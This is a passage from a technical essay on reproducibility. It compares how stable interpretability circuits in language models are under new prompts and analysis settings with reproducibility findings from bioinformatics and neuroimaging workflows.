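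TransformerLens suggests reducing rounding differences by using a more precise number format or skipping the weight processing. Folding and centring the weights produces a model that is equivalent to the original only in exact arithmetic, and in practice the changed weights round differently. A checker who finds a large difference in a mixture-of-experts model can compare which experts each token used in the two runs before treating the difference as a bug.

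## How much circuits change with new prompts and analysis choices

The fifth condition for relying on a saved file is that the result does not depend on the particular prompts and settings used. To test this, a researcher has to draw new prompts or change the settings, then check whether the same circuit comes out. Researchers who have done this in several recent studies agree that the selected edges often change, but disagree about how much it matters.

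### A circuit as an estimate

Méloux and colleagues treat circuit discovery as a statistical estimation problem. Each edge has a true average score over all the prompts that fit the task:

μ_e = E[S(e)]

Nobody can run all those prompts, so researchers estimate the averages they compare with the threshold. If an edge's average is near the threshold, its estimate can fall on the other side in a new sample of prompts.

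How often this happens depends on how much an edge's score varies between prompts. Méloux and colleagues computed exact scores in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification and for Greater-Than, where the model completes a span of years with a later year. The standard deviation of an edge's score was often about half its mean. In that case, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 5%, and the averages from two such samples differ by about 5.6%. In the earlier example of a 300-edge circuit, that difference would move about 28 edges across the threshold and give a Jaccard index of 0.91, whereas rounding in fp32 would move none.

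### Attribution patching

Few studies use exact scores for edges, because they take too long to compute. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and Méloux and colleagues count two forward passes per edge and prompt, or about 6.5 million passes for 100 prompts. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the scores for a prompt pair from two forward passes and one backward pass:

1. Run the clean and corrupted prompts, and record the values that each edge carries in both.
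2. Run a backward pass on the clean prompt. This gives the gradient, which is how fast the logit difference changes when each value changes slightly.
3. For each edge, multiply the change in each value by its gradient and add the results.

As a formula, with a_i for the values on edge e and Y for the logit difference:

S(e) ≈ Σ_i (a_i(x_corr) − a_i(x)) × ∂Y/∂a_i

Edge attribution patching (EAP) assumes that the logit difference changes in a straight line, which can be badly wrong. Suppose an edge carries a single number, which is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The logit difference rises by 2 as the number goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. Patching in the corrupted value therefore lowers the logit difference by 2. But EAP uses the slope at the clean value, which is zero, so it estimates no effect.

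The integrated-gradients variant, EAP-IG, measures the slope at several points between the two prompts. It blends their token embeddings in equal steps, averages the slopes, and multiplies that average by the total change. If the number goes from 0 to 3 in three equal steps, the slopes at the start of each step are 2, 0 and 0. Their average is 2/3, and multiplying it by the total change of 3 gives the correct effect of 2.

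Approximation adds to the variation between prompts. Méloux and colleagues found that the standard deviation of an edge's EAP score was often larger than the mean score. If the standard deviation equaled the mean, about 56 edges would cross the threshold in the 300-edge example, and the Jaccard index would fall to 0.83.

### Circuits from resampled prompts

Méloux and colleagues then used EAP-IG to find circuits in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of that Llama model. They added a third task, subject-verb agreement, in which the model chooses between singular and plural verbs. They varied the prompts in three ways:

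- *Bootstrap resampling.* They drew prompts from the original dataset with replacement, so some appeared more than once and others not at all. They repeated this 100 times.
- *New datasets.* They generated new prompts for the same task.
- *Paraphrases.* They reworded the prompts, except for subject-verb agreement.

The mean Jaccard index between circuits was 0.561 for bootstrap samples, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples.

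The bootstrap average combines very different cases. Circuit error in this table is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model make different predictions:

| Task | Model | Mean Jaccard index | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 11% |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 66% |
| | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 69% |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 21% |
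| | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 21% |
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 8% |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 80% |
| | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 75% |

Only GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement passes the suggested minimum. When Méloux and colleagues compared settings, EAP-IG usually found a circuit with a single edge for this case, so little could vary. Without this case, the average falls to 0.50.

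Four of the Llama circuits fail to match the full model on most prompts, so few researchers would publish them even if they were stable. The GPT-2 small circuits for indirect object identification are a better guide to published work. They matched the model on 89% of prompts, and a typical pair shared about 80% of their edges.

New datasets gave more stable circuits than bootstrap samples, which is surprising because new prompts should cause at least as much variation as resampling the old ones if the datasets are the same size. For Llama-3.2-1B on indirect object identification, the circuit error was also higher with bootstrap samples (66%) than with new datasets (15%). Something else, such as the number of prompts, may have differed between the experiments. The gap between 0.561 and 0.790 is therefore weak evidence that circuits change less with new wording than with a new sample.

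### Circuits from different settings

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and compared seven combinations of scoring method, averaging and ablation. For each task, they measured how much the circuit from each combination overlapped with the median circuit.

For the instruction-tuned Llama on Greater-Than, the median circuit had 28 edges. Combining scores by their median instead of their sum and patching in values from the corrupted prompt instead of averages together gave a circuit with 10 edges, only 3 of which were also in the median circuit (a Jaccard index of 0.086). On indirect object identification, the lowest index was 0.071, from circuits of 9 and 6 edges with one in common. Differences in size explain part of the low overlap, since circuits of 10 and 28 edges can't have an index above 0.36.

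In GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the same two choices did not change the 20 selected edges. But a version of EAP-IG that blends activations instead of embeddings selected 5 edges, only one of which was among those 20. The two circuits had almost the same error, at 10% and 11%.

When Méloux and colleagues varied several settings and the data together, they obtained 330 circuits for the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small. Of the 32,491 edges, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, 94 in at least 30% of them, and fewer than ten in more than 80%. More than 98% of the edges therefore appeared in no circuit, but the circuits differed in which of the remaining edges they included.

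Méloux and colleagues tested only EAP and its variants, on three tasks with clear rules. They also gave every edge equal weight, so losing a central edge changes their index as much as losing a minor one. They note that unstable circuits don't prove that a model has several equally good circuits for a task, because small samples and approximate scores can also cause instability.

### Better scores and different templates

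Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, attribute some of the instability to how EAP-IG weights gradients. Suppose the edge's value in the example above goes from 0 to 0.5, then 1, then 3, instead of rising evenly from 0 to 3. The slopes at the start of each step are 2, 2 and 0. EAP-IG multiplies their average, 4/3, by the total change of 3 and gets 4, twice the true effect. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each slope by the change in its own step and adds the results, giving 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 2 = 2.

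CEAP was tested on four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using four sets of 1,000 prompts for each task, drawn from about 10,000. Its circuits from different sets overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's did, so better scoring can remove some of the variation, though not the variation in the exact scores.

Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the prompt templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between them.

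An edge's average score over both groups depends on the mix of templates. Suppose an edge scores 0.30 on one group and 0 on the other, and the threshold is 0.10. If half the prompts come from the first group, the average is 0.15 and the edge is included in the circuit. If only 30% do, the average is 0.09 and the edge is excluded. The higher overlap that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases doesn't rule out this effect, because they averaged scores over whole datasets before comparing circuits.

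Wu and colleagues conclude that finding one complete circuit for a task may be impossible, since people can word a task in countless ways. In one case, patching a circuit meant to promote plural verbs made the model favour singular verbs on another prompt. They also found that in models trained to have few nonzero weights, circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks.

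A circuit that works well on average can have a very poor faithfulness score on a single prompt, but Wu and colleagues consider this kind of variation largely harmless. They measure how far the output metric shifts between the corrupted and clean prompts, divide the circuit's shift by the full model's, and define unfaithfulness as the distance of this ratio from 1. If the model's shift is 0.80 and the circuit's is 0.60, unfaithfulness is 0.25. If the shifts are 0.01 and 0.21, it is 20, even though the two shifts differ by 0.20 in both cases. They found that extreme scores usually came from prompts on which the full model's shift was close to zero. Readers can recognise these cases if the saved file includes both shifts, but not if it includes only the ratio.

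### Different edges with the same function

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ask in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* whether circuits with different edges work differently. In their copying task, the model has to predict "D" after a sequence like "A B C D … A B C". They kept the template fixed and varied how common the tokens were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They used ACDC to extract three circuits for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, 75 in total.

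Circuits from different bands had average Jaccard indices between 0.37 and 0.76, depending on the model. Circuits from new samples of the same band had indices only 0.01 to 0.03 higher, so most of the difference came from drawing new prompts and running the search again. Without the same-band comparison, the first set of indices could suggest that the models process rare and common words differently.

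The different circuits also worked almost equally well on each other's prompts. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits from the same band. Yet across the five models, circuits were on average 99% to 102% as accurate on another sample from their band as on the sample used to find them. Bayat Makou and colleagues also added edges found in only one condition to the edges common to all five. This improved accuracy on the other conditions by, on average, 81% to 97% as much as on the edges' own condition.

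To check that the method could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers as a control. These models followed one of two rules, depending on the first token: copy from the prompt, or answer from a memorised table. Ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. Circuits for the same rule had a Jaccard index of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for different rules, and edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

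These findings don't contradict Wu and colleagues' result on templates, because changing the vocabulary alters a prompt less than rewording it does. Bayat Makou and colleagues found similar transfer on subject-verb agreement, but again varied only word frequency. Testing each template's circuit on the other templates would show whether the differences between templates affect function. ACDC also kept or removed each edge at all token positions together, so the study could miss mechanisms that use the same edge at different positions.

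Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that a circuit's accuracy can depend on which connections are kept during testing, which a list of edges doesn't show. Many researchers keep every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected edge. For the edges common to all five conditions, this raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest, compared with keeping only the selected edges.

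A stable circuit can also be uninformative. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five models. Circuits made of attention heads and MLPs were highly consistent within a task. But removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy on a task about as much as removing that task's own circuit, because the circuits shared most of their components. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their task but much less consistent. A high Jaccard index may therefore mean that the method keeps finding components the model needs for almost any task.

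### A guarantee for small changes to the prompts

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, select only edges that survive random changes to the dataset. Their procedure works with any discovery method:

1. Make 1,000 smaller datasets by deleting each prompt with probability p.
2. Find a circuit from each smaller dataset.
3. Include an edge if it is in more than a share τ of the circuits, and exclude it if it is missing from more than τ. Leave the remaining edges undecided and out of the final circuit.

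The included and excluded edges come with a guarantee against any combination of up to r insertions, deletions and substitutions of prompts, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

Random deletion often removes the changed prompts. If someone alters r prompts, a smaller dataset contains none of them with probability p^r, in which case the changes have no effect. The share of circuits that contain a given edge can therefore change by at most 1 − p^r. For indirect object identification, Anani and colleagues used p = 0.95 and τ = 0.90, which gives r = 9. Nine changes can lower an edge's share by at most 0.37, from 0.90 to 0.53, while ten could take it just below one half.

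The proof establishes with 99.9% confidence that, after up to r changes, an included edge would still be in most of the circuits and an excluded edge would still be missing from most. Anani and colleagues state the theorem more strongly, as saying that the edge keeps its certified status. But an edge whose share falls from 0.90 to 0.53 no longer passes the cutoff of 0.90, so a new run could leave it undecided.

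The guarantee covers less variation than a bootstrap test. Anani and colleagues used 100 prompts per language task, and a bootstrap sample of 100 leaves out about 37, far more than nine. They reach r = 50 for Greater-Than by deleting each prompt with probability 0.99. The smaller datasets then contain one prompt on average, and more than a third would be empty. The guarantee also doesn't cover a different scoring method, a different type of ablation, or a model retrained with a new seed. Trott (2025) found in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that the same kind of attention head may appear in another position when the seed changes.

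The procedure seems to remove unnecessary edges. On ordinary test prompts for three language tasks, the certified circuits had 38% to 75% fewer edges than the EAP-IG circuits and were just as accurate.

### What a saved score file can show

Saved scores come from one sample of prompts. Applying the published threshold to the saved averages gives the published circuit every time, with a Jaccard index of 1.00, whether the circuit from a new sample would match the published one at 0.95 or 0.50. A perfect match therefore doesn't show how much the circuit varies between samples.

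Readers can estimate this variation without the model if the file has a score for each prompt. Suppose the threshold is 0.10 and two edges have these scores on four prompts:

- Edge A: 0.105, 0.11, 0.11 and 0.115
- Edge B: 0.02, 0.05, 0.09 and 0.28

Edges A and B both average 0.11, so they look equally secure in a file of averages. But edge A passes in every bootstrap sample, while edge B fails in the 32% of samples that leave out the fourth prompt and in some that include it only once.

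The same approach makes certification much faster. For an image model, Anani and colleagues took 1,007 seconds to find 1,000 circuits by running the model each time. When they saved the scores for each image and resampled those instead, the whole procedure took 2.4 seconds.

Storage is rarely an obstacle. In fp32, scores for all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts take up about 130 megabytes, compared with 130 kilobytes for the averages. The table shows what readers can do with each kind of file without running the model:

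| Saved file | Change the threshold | Resample the prompts | Compare templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of selected edges | No | No | No |
| Average score for each edge | Yes | No | No |
| Score for each edge and prompt | Yes | Yes | If the file labels them |

A file with averages and standard deviations falls between the last two rows. From it, readers can estimate how likely each edge is to cross the threshold, but not which edges tend to cross together.

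Even with per-prompt scores, readers can't use resampling to learn how a circuit would change with a template that the original researchers never used. If the scores are EAP estimates, resampling doesn't remove their approximation errors. Readers also need to run the model to measure the faithfulness of each new circuit.

The approach doesn't work for ACDC because its later measurements depend on its earlier decisions, so the search has to run again on the model for every new sample. Bayat Makou and colleagues drew only three samples per condition because their extractions took about 736 GPU-hours.

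## What bioinformatics found when it reran its workflows

Biologists who study genomes and brain scans also work with long chains of saved files, and for more than a decade some of them have measured what happens when they rerun the chain. They usually keep the data fixed and change one thing, such as the operating system or a package version.

### From a tissue sample to a list of genes

Bioinformaticians call such a chain a workflow or a pipeline. Each program in it reads the files that earlier programs wrote. RNA sequencing, which measures how active each gene is, typically goes like this:

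1. A sequencing machine reads short pieces of RNA from a tissue sample and writes them to a file of raw reads.
2. An alignment program works out which part of the genome each read comes from.
3. A counting program adds up the reads for each gene. In single-cell studies, the result is a count matrix with one number for each gene in each cell.
4. A statistics program compares groups of cells and selects the genes whose activity differs, often those with a p-value below 0.05.
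5. The researcher draws a biological conclusion, for example that certain genes mark a type of immune cell.

Workflows that analyze DNA often end in variant calling, which lists the places where a person's DNA differs from a reference genome. Workflows can have many steps. In the seminar talk *Nextflow*, Floden (2018) describes one with 70 tasks, 55 scripts and 39 software tools and libraries.

Anyone checking such a study has to choose which step of the workflow to start from. In *Investigating reproducibility and tracking provenance*, Kanwal, Khan and colleagues (2017) estimate that a typical analysis of one person's protein-coding DNA needs a terabyte of storage and up to 64 gigabytes of memory. Starting from the count matrix is much easier, and the two most popular packages for single-cell data, Seurat and Scanpy, take that matrix as their input.

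The matrix already reflects choices made by the software that produced it, however. *The impact of package selection and versioning on single-cell RNA-seq analysis* (Rich, Moses and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of Cell Ranger, a program that turns reads into counts. Version 6 leaves out reads from introns, the stretches that a cell cuts out of its RNA before using it, while version 7 counts them by default. The same reads therefore give a different matrix after an update, and the differences carried through to every later step the study examined. Someone who starts from a saved matrix inherits this choice, just as someone who starts from saved activations may inherit the centring that an old TransformerLens default applied.

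### One pipeline on different operating systems

In *Using the Nextflow framework for reproducible in-silico omics analyses*, Di Tommaso, Floden and colleagues (2017) ran the same RNA analysis on a Mac and a Linux computer. They used Kallisto to estimate gene activity and Sleuth to find genes whose activity differed between conditions. Of 6,138 significant genes in total, 67 were significant only on the Mac and 72 only on Linux.

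If the total counts every gene that was significant on either system, the two lists have a Jaccard index of 0.98. The earlier estimate gives about the same overlap for a circuit whose edge scores shift by 1%. The overall results hardly change, but a researcher writing about one of those 139 genes would reach a different conclusion on the other computer.

Floden's talk includes a second comparison, from Di Tommaso, Chatzou and colleagues (2017), *Nextflow enables reproducible computational workflows*. A pipeline called Companion searched the genome of the parasite *Leishmania infantum* for genes on three systems:

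| | Amazon Linux | Debian Linux | Mac |
|---|---|---|---|
| All genes | 7,781 | 7,783 | 7,771 |
| Coding genes | 7,580 | 7,580 | 7,570 |
| Transfer RNA genes | 88 | 90 | 88 |

The gap between the two Linux systems matches the two extra transfer RNA genes, and the Mac found ten fewer coding genes. Both Linux runs found 7,580 coding genes, but equal totals don't establish that they found the same genes. Two probes with equal accuracy can likewise disagree about individual examples.

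Di Tommaso and colleagues made the Mac and Linux results of the RNA analysis identical by running the pipeline in a container. A container packages a program with the libraries and operating system files it needs, so everyone who runs it uses the same versions. A Mac runs a Linux container inside a virtual machine, so both computers were running the same Linux software. This agreement doesn't show which of the original gene lists was closer to the truth. According to Nextflow's announcement of the *Nature Biotechnology* paper, three analyses gave different results on different systems, and containers made them consistent.

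A container also doesn't include the processor. In *A workflow reproducibility scale for automatic validation of biological interpretation results*, Suetake, Fukusato and colleagues (2023) tried three well-maintained, containerized workflows on a Linux machine with an Intel processor and on a newer Mac with an Arm processor. Every run on the Mac failed or never finished.

This gap matters more for language models. A container can fix the versions of PyTorch, transformers and TransformerLens, which would prevent most problems with changed defaults. But the GPU and its driver belong to the host machine, so researchers who run the same container on an A100 and an H100 should still expect slightly different activations.

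### How one bit changes a brain measurement

Di Tommaso and colleagues compared only the final gene lists. Glatard, Lewis and colleagues (2015), in *Reproducibility of neuroimaging analyses across operating systems*, followed the differences back to individual calculations. They ran the same brain imaging programs on two versions of Linux, one with a mathematical library from 2006 and the other with one from 2013. Both computer clusters had Intel Xeon processors. The data were scans of 150 people, and three programs from the FSL package gave very different pictures:

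- The program that separates the brain from the skull gave identical results for all 150 people.
- The program that sorts brain tissue into grey matter, white matter and fluid gave different results for everyone, but the differences were tiny. The average Dice coefficient was 0.9997. This measure of overlap is twice the shared volume divided by the sum of the two volumes.
- The program that outlines 15 small structures deep in the brain gave identical outlines in only 286 of 2,250 cases, or 12.7%. Most Dice coefficients were still around 0.99, but the lowest was 0.59, which corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.42.

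Glatard and colleagues recorded the programs' calls to the mathematical library and compared them line by line. For one scan, the program that outlines deep structures made 43 million calls before anything differed. Then the cosine function, given the same input, returned a result that differed in the last digit, by roughly one part in ten million, because the newer library calculates cosines slightly differently in fp32.

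Soon afterwards, the two runs began to call different functions. Glatard and colleagues think this happened because the program rounds some values to decide how many times to repeat a loop. If a value is just above 3 on one system and just below 3 on the other, rounding down gives 3 and 2, so one run repeats the loop one more time. The two runs then do different work, and their results can differ by much more than the original error.

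The same study looked at brain activity in 37 people. The final results differed between the systems for 12 of them, the same 12 for whom an early step, the correction for head movement, had differed. These corrections differed by less than a hundred-thousandth of a millimetre and a tenth of a degree, but a later step that rescales the image intensities greatly enlarged the differences.

Saved intermediate results help find the steps where a rerun diverges from the original. *File-based localization of numerical perturbations in data analysis pipelines* (2020) compares the files that each process writes on two versions of CentOS Linux. In a pipeline that prepares brain scans, this comparison located differences in the steps that align and warp images. A checker who has both the saved and the regenerated activations for every layer can similarly find the first layer where they differ. With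 only the final scores, the checker could tell that something had changed but couldn't locate the change.

### Updating software in the middle of a study

A change of software version can matter more than a change of machine. *The Effects of FreeSurfer Version, Workstation Type, and Macintosh Operating System Version* (Gronenschild, Habets and colleagues, 2012) measured both effects on the same 30 brain scans. FreeSurfer calculates the volume of brain structures and the thickness of the cortex. It can take 20 to 30 hours per brain, so research groups often spread the work over several computers.

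Repeated runs on the same workstation with the same software versions gave identical results, even when eight analyses ran at once. But volumes differed by an average of 8.8%, and cortical thickness by 2.8%, between FreeSurfer 5.0.0 and the two earlier versions. The difference in volume reached 64% for one structure. Switching between a Mac and a Hewlett-Packard workstation, or between two versions of the Mac operating system, had about half as much effect. Gronenschild and colleagues note that the differences are similar in size to the effects reported for neurodegenerative disease.

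Such a difference is more likely to damage a study if it consistently goes in one direction, because averaging over many people can cancel out random changes but not a consistent shift. Between the Mac and the Hewlett-Packard workstation, volumes differed by about 4%, but some structures measured larger and others smaller, and none of the changes was statistically significant across the 30 people. With the new FreeSurfer version, about half of the structures showed statistically significant changes.

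Gronenschild and colleagues advise against updating FreeSurfer or the operating system during a study unless researchers repeat the whole analysis. If researchers processed patients' scans with the old version and healthy volunteers' scans with the new one, the software could create a difference between the groups.

Interpretability researchers can make the same mistake with cached activations. Suppose a team saves activations for honest transcripts, a software update then changes the default number format or the centring, and the team later runs the model on new deceptive transcripts. A probe trained to separate the two sets could score well by detecting the software version instead of deception. This can happen even if the old file is sound, and regenerating both sets in the same environment avoids it.

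### Different packages for the same analysis

Rich and colleagues studied a more common situation, in which two researchers use different packages for what they believe is the same analysis. They ran Seurat and Scanpy with default settings on the same count matrix from about 10,000 human blood cells.

The first steps, which filter out poor data and put cells on a common scale, gave identical results. Each package then selected the genes that vary most between cells, and the two selections had a Jaccard index of only 0.22. Both packages offer both selection methods but use different ones by default. Choosing the same method removed the difference.

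The last step finds marker genes, which distinguish one group of cells from the rest. At this step the Jaccard index was 0.62, and Seurat found about 50% more genes. Rich and colleagues traced the gap partly to differences in how the packages correct for the number of tests and for tied values, and partly to Seurat discarding some genes before testing. Matching these settings raised the index to 0.73, and using the same groups of cells as well raised it to 0.99. Most of the disagreement therefore came from choices that a methods section could state in a few lines.

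Versions of the same package also disagreed. When Seurat went from version 4 to version 5, its developers changed how it calculates the fold change, the ratio of a gene's activity in one group to its activity in the others. To avoid dividing by zero, programs add a small number called a pseudocount. An invented example shows how much this can matter. If a gene's average activity is 0.3 in one group and 0.1 elsewhere, its fold change on a log scale is

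log₂((0.3 + 1) / (0.1 + 1)) ≈ 0.24

with a pseudocount of 1, but with a pseudocount of 0.001 it is

log₂((0.3 + 0.001) / (0.1 + 0.001)) ≈ 1.58

By default, version 4 kept only genes with a value of at least 0.25, so the first result would just miss the cutoff and the second would pass easily. Version 5 also lowered the default cutoff to 0.1. Someone who runs an old script unchanged with the new version can therefore get a different list of genes from the same matrix.

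Rich and colleagues judged the size of these differences by comparing them with two other sources of variation, one of which was the amount of data. Switching packages changed the results about as much as discarding more than 95% of the reads or more than 80% of the cells. This is striking because researchers pay for reads and cells but often choose a package based on the programming language they know.

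The other was the random seed. When the two packages grouped the cells from identical inputs with a method called Louvain, the groupings had an agreement score of 0.85, where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. Two seeds within one package reached 0.96, so the seed alone doesn't explain the difference between packages. For groupings based on UMAP, a method for drawing cells on a two-dimensional map, the score was 0.69 between packages and 0.64 between seeds, so changing the seed caused at least as much disagreement as changing the package. Without the comparison of seeds, the 0.69 would have looked like a difference between packages.

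Moving a saved file between packages can also introduce errors. In *anndataR improves interoperability between R and Python in single-cell transcriptomics*, Deconinck, Zappia and colleagues (2026) explain that one common format stores cells in rows and genes in columns, while two others do the opposite. Some kinds of data have no matching place in another format. They test their converter with round trips, in which one language writes a file and the other reads it back, and they compare the files that both languages produce. Libraries that exchange saved activations could use the same test with an array whose dimensions all have different lengths, so that the test would detect a swapped axis.

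### Steps missing from the description

Kanwal and colleagues built the same variant-calling workflow in three systems to learn what a workflow's written description leaves out. They noted everything they had to supply themselves. They used data from chromosome 21 of a person whose DNA many laboratories have analysed.

Cpipe is a ready-made command-line pipeline. Its scripts contained fixed paths, so files had to be in particular folders. It also relied on a copyrighted program that users had to obtain themselves, and a separate script prepared the reference genome.

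Galaxy lets users assemble a workflow on screen and draws a diagram of it. It ran several steps without displaying them, such as sorting the aligned reads and indexing the reference genome. The final diagram left out five of the tools Galaxy had used, so someone rebuilding the workflow from the diagram would have had to identify them independently. More than 80 public Galaxy servers also offered different sets of tools, so a workflow from one might not run on another.

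With the Common Workflow Language (CWL), the user writes down every step, input and setting. This left fewer details unstated than the other approaches, but Kanwal and colleagues had to write many of the definitions themselves and needed help from the CWL team.

The study reports no differences between the three systems' lists of variants, so it is evidence of missing information, not of wrong results. Many papers give even less information than these systems do. Kanwal and colleagues cite a review of 50 papers that used BWA, a popular alignment program. Only seven of them stated its version and all its settings.

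Galaxy's hidden steps resemble the old TransformerLens defaults. A researcher who wrote a methods section from only their own code would leave out the folding, the centring and the start token, even if they were trying to be complete.

### Comparing biological features within a tolerance

If small differences are normal, a checker needs a rule for deciding which ones are acceptable. The simplest automatic check compares checksums, which are hashes of each file's contents, but it rejects too many equivalent files. Suetake and colleagues ran a variant-calling workflow twice on the same machine, and all five output files had different checksums. The biological content was the same, but the program had written file paths and the time of the run into the file headers.

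Their alternative is a scale with four levels, which a program called Tonkaz assigns to each output file:

| Level | Name | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Fully reproduced | Both runs produced the file, with the same checksum |
| 2 | Acceptable differences | The checksums differ, but the biological features agree within a tolerance |
| 1 | Unacceptable differences | At least one feature differs by more than the tolerance |
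| 0 | Not reproduced | Only one run produced the file |

The features depend on the type of file. For aligned reads, they include the number of reads the program could place on the genome and their share of the total. For variants, they include the number of variants and how frequent they are. The default tolerance is 0.05. If the first run placed 1,000,000 reads and the second placed 980,000, the difference is 2% and the file gets level 2. If the second run had placed 900,000, the file would get level 1.

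Suetake and colleagues tested the scale on an RNA workflow that writes 872 files. Tonkaz compared the 25 whose formats it recognises as holding biological results:

| Change from the first run | Level 3 | Level 2 | Level 1 | Level 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier version of the workflow | 13 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Two of the six input files missing | 8 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Mac with an Arm processor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

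In the repeat run, the five files at level 2 contained the same aligned reads in a different order. The earlier version of the workflow used different versions of three tools, which changed the number of reads placed by less than 5%. When input files were missing, the files for a sample that had lost half its reads fell to level 1, and those for a sample that had lost all its reads fell to level 0. Comparing checksums alone would have reported a failure in all four tests, including the one in which nothing had changed.

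When the researchers compared all 872 files, some got level 0 only because their names contained a random string or the time of the run, so Tonkaz ignores most files. It also doesn't score the whole workflow, because the acceptable difference depends on the purpose. Suetake and colleagues suggest a lower tolerance for medical uses. They also point out that feature-extraction tools can change between versions, so the comparison itself may not be reproducible.

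The scale is a clear improvement on comparing bytes, but its features summarize a whole file. Two runs could map the same number of reads, but to different genes, and still get level 2. The 5% tolerance is also a convention, unrelated to the margin by which any particular finding holds. A 1% difference in the number of reads could move a gene's p-value from 0.049 to above 0.05.

Both weaknesses would be serious in a circuit study. Removing GPT-2 small's usual name-copying heads lowered the logit difference by only 5%. A checker who used the logit difference as the feature and 0.05 as the tolerance might accept a run in which those heads did nothing. It would be better to compare the quantities that support the conclusion, such as the score of each head the paper names, and to base the tolerance on how far each score is from the threshold. The levels could stay the same. A regenerated file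 with a different content hash but the same heads above the threshold would be at level 2, and a file in which a named head falls below the threshold would be at level 1.

### How workflow engines decide to reuse a step

Workflow engines such as Nextflow and Snakemake can resume an interrupted run from the last finished step. *Complete Data Analysis Workflow for Quantitative DIA Mass Spectrometry Using Nextflow* (2026), which describes a workflow for measuring proteins, gives this as one reason for choosing Nextflow. To resume safely, the engine has to detect which saved results are still valid.

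When a user resumes a run, Nextflow calculates a key for each task. The key covers the text of the task's script, the input values and the name of the container. For each input file, it normally covers the path, the size and the time of the last change, but not the contents. If an earlier task has the same key and its output files still exist, Nextflow reuses them. Otherwise it runs the task again.

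Leaving file contents out of the key saves time, since reading hundreds of gigabytes to calculate it would be slow. But copying an unchanged file to another folder then triggers a new run. A stricter setting reads the contents.

Snakemake originally looked only at file times, repeating a step if an input was newer than the output. A user who changed a setting in the workflow but not the data would therefore get the old result. Since version 7.8, released in 2022, Snakemake by default also repeats a step when its code, settings, list of inputs or software environment changes.

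Both engines can still miss changes outside what they track:

- A container's name can stay the same while its developers replace the contents, which often happens with names that end in "latest".
- A script may call another program on the same computer, and an update to that program leaves the script's text unchanged.
- A step may download data from an online database. Suetake and colleagues mention such databases as a reason why the same workflow can give different results later.
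- Neither key records the type of processor. If a run resumes on another machine, the final result can combine files from both.

For a study of activations, the equivalent gaps are the model revision, the type of GPU, the batch size and the version of any library outside the container. A change in any of these can leave a stale cache, so a successful resumed run is weak evidence that the results were regenerated. Turning off reuse and writing to an empty folder ensures that every step runs.

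### Working back from published data to errors

A rerun requires the original code, which is often unavailable, but a checker can still find a lot without it. In their 2009 paper, *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines*, the statisticians Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes examined a series of studies which claimed that gene activity in laboratory-grown cancer cells could predict which patients would respond to a chemotherapy drug. The studies didn't describe their methods well enough for anyone to repeat them, so Baggerly and Coombes used the raw data and the reported results to infer what the researchers had done. They called this approach forensic bioinformatics.

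Five case studies revealed simple errors. Some gene lists were off by one row, so each result carried the name of the neighbouring gene. In other cases the labels for sensitive and resistant cells were swapped, so a prediction that a drug would work meant that it would not. Clinical trials were already assigning patients to treatments based on these results. The trials later ended, and journals retracted several of the papers.

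A faithful rerun would have repeated these errors, even inside a container. Baggerly and Coombes found them by comparing files that should have agreed, such as the reported genes and the measurements for those genes.

Cached reproductions can include the same kind of comparison. A checker with saved activations and labels can test whether the labels match the prompts, whether the same example appears twice, and whether a probe works better on activations from a neighbouring layer or token than on those from the layer and token the paper names. The last test would catch a shifted index that regeneration with the original code would miss. These checks require the activations and prompts themselves, because a file with only the final accuracies would offer almost nothing to compare.

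### Where the comparison with biology breaks down

Both fields pass files through a series of steps, depend on libraries that change, and apply thresholds at the end. The comparison is weaker at the first step. Running a model on a prompt corresponds to sequencing a tissue sample, and none of the studies above repeated that step. They all started from saved reads, counts or scans, so their reruns correspond to reproductions from cached activations.

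Biologists normally treat raw reads as the starting point, and they often have no alternative, because sequencing uses up material and patient samples can be irreplaceable. Even if some tissue is left, a second run reads different molecules, so the new file never matches the old one exactly and a moderate difference is hard to interpret. An open model can be run on the same tokens any number of times, and Cankaya found that the same configuration usually returns the same bits. Regenerating activations is therefore a stricter test than sequencing a sample again, and often a cheaper one. Biologists have a good reason to start from raw reads, but it doesn't extend to saved activations from an open model.

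When a company keeps a model's weights private, outsiders are in a position more like the biologists'. The reason is different, because the company could run the model again or let someone else do it. Genomics has a similar problem with patients' DNA, which researchers can't freely publish. Kanwal and colleagues recommend secure, controlled access to it, which lets others check the work without a public release.

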